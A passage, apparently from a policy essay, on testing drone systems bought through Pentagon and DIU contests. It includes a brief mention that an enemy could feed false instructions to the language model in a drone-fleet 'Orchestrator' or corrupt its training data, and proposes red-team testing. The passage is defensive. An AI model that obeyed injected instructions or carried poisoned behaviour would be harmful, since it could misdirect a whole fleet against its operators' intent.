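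Demonstrations also miss problems unrelated to performance. Most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in Pentagon drone contracts failed to comply with a ban on Chinese-made parts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. In a 2025 DIU contest, Marine Corps evaluators picked five winners, whose products then had to pass a cybersecurity review and a supply chain check (Maher 2025, *DIU names five winners from inaugural Project G.I. prize challenge*). This order is sensible because the checks are slow and would be wasted on products that operators don't want.

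An Orchestrator needs more checks than a single drone does, since one fault could misdirect a whole fleet. Strachan warns that an enemy might feed false instructions to the language model or corrupt its training data. A company could pass every sprint without its system facing either attack. DIU could start with a small contract that lets a single unit use the system on exercises for several months, while specialists attack it and testers measure what its operators understand. Larger orders would depend on the results, and the supplier would have to repeat the main tests whenever it replaced the language model.
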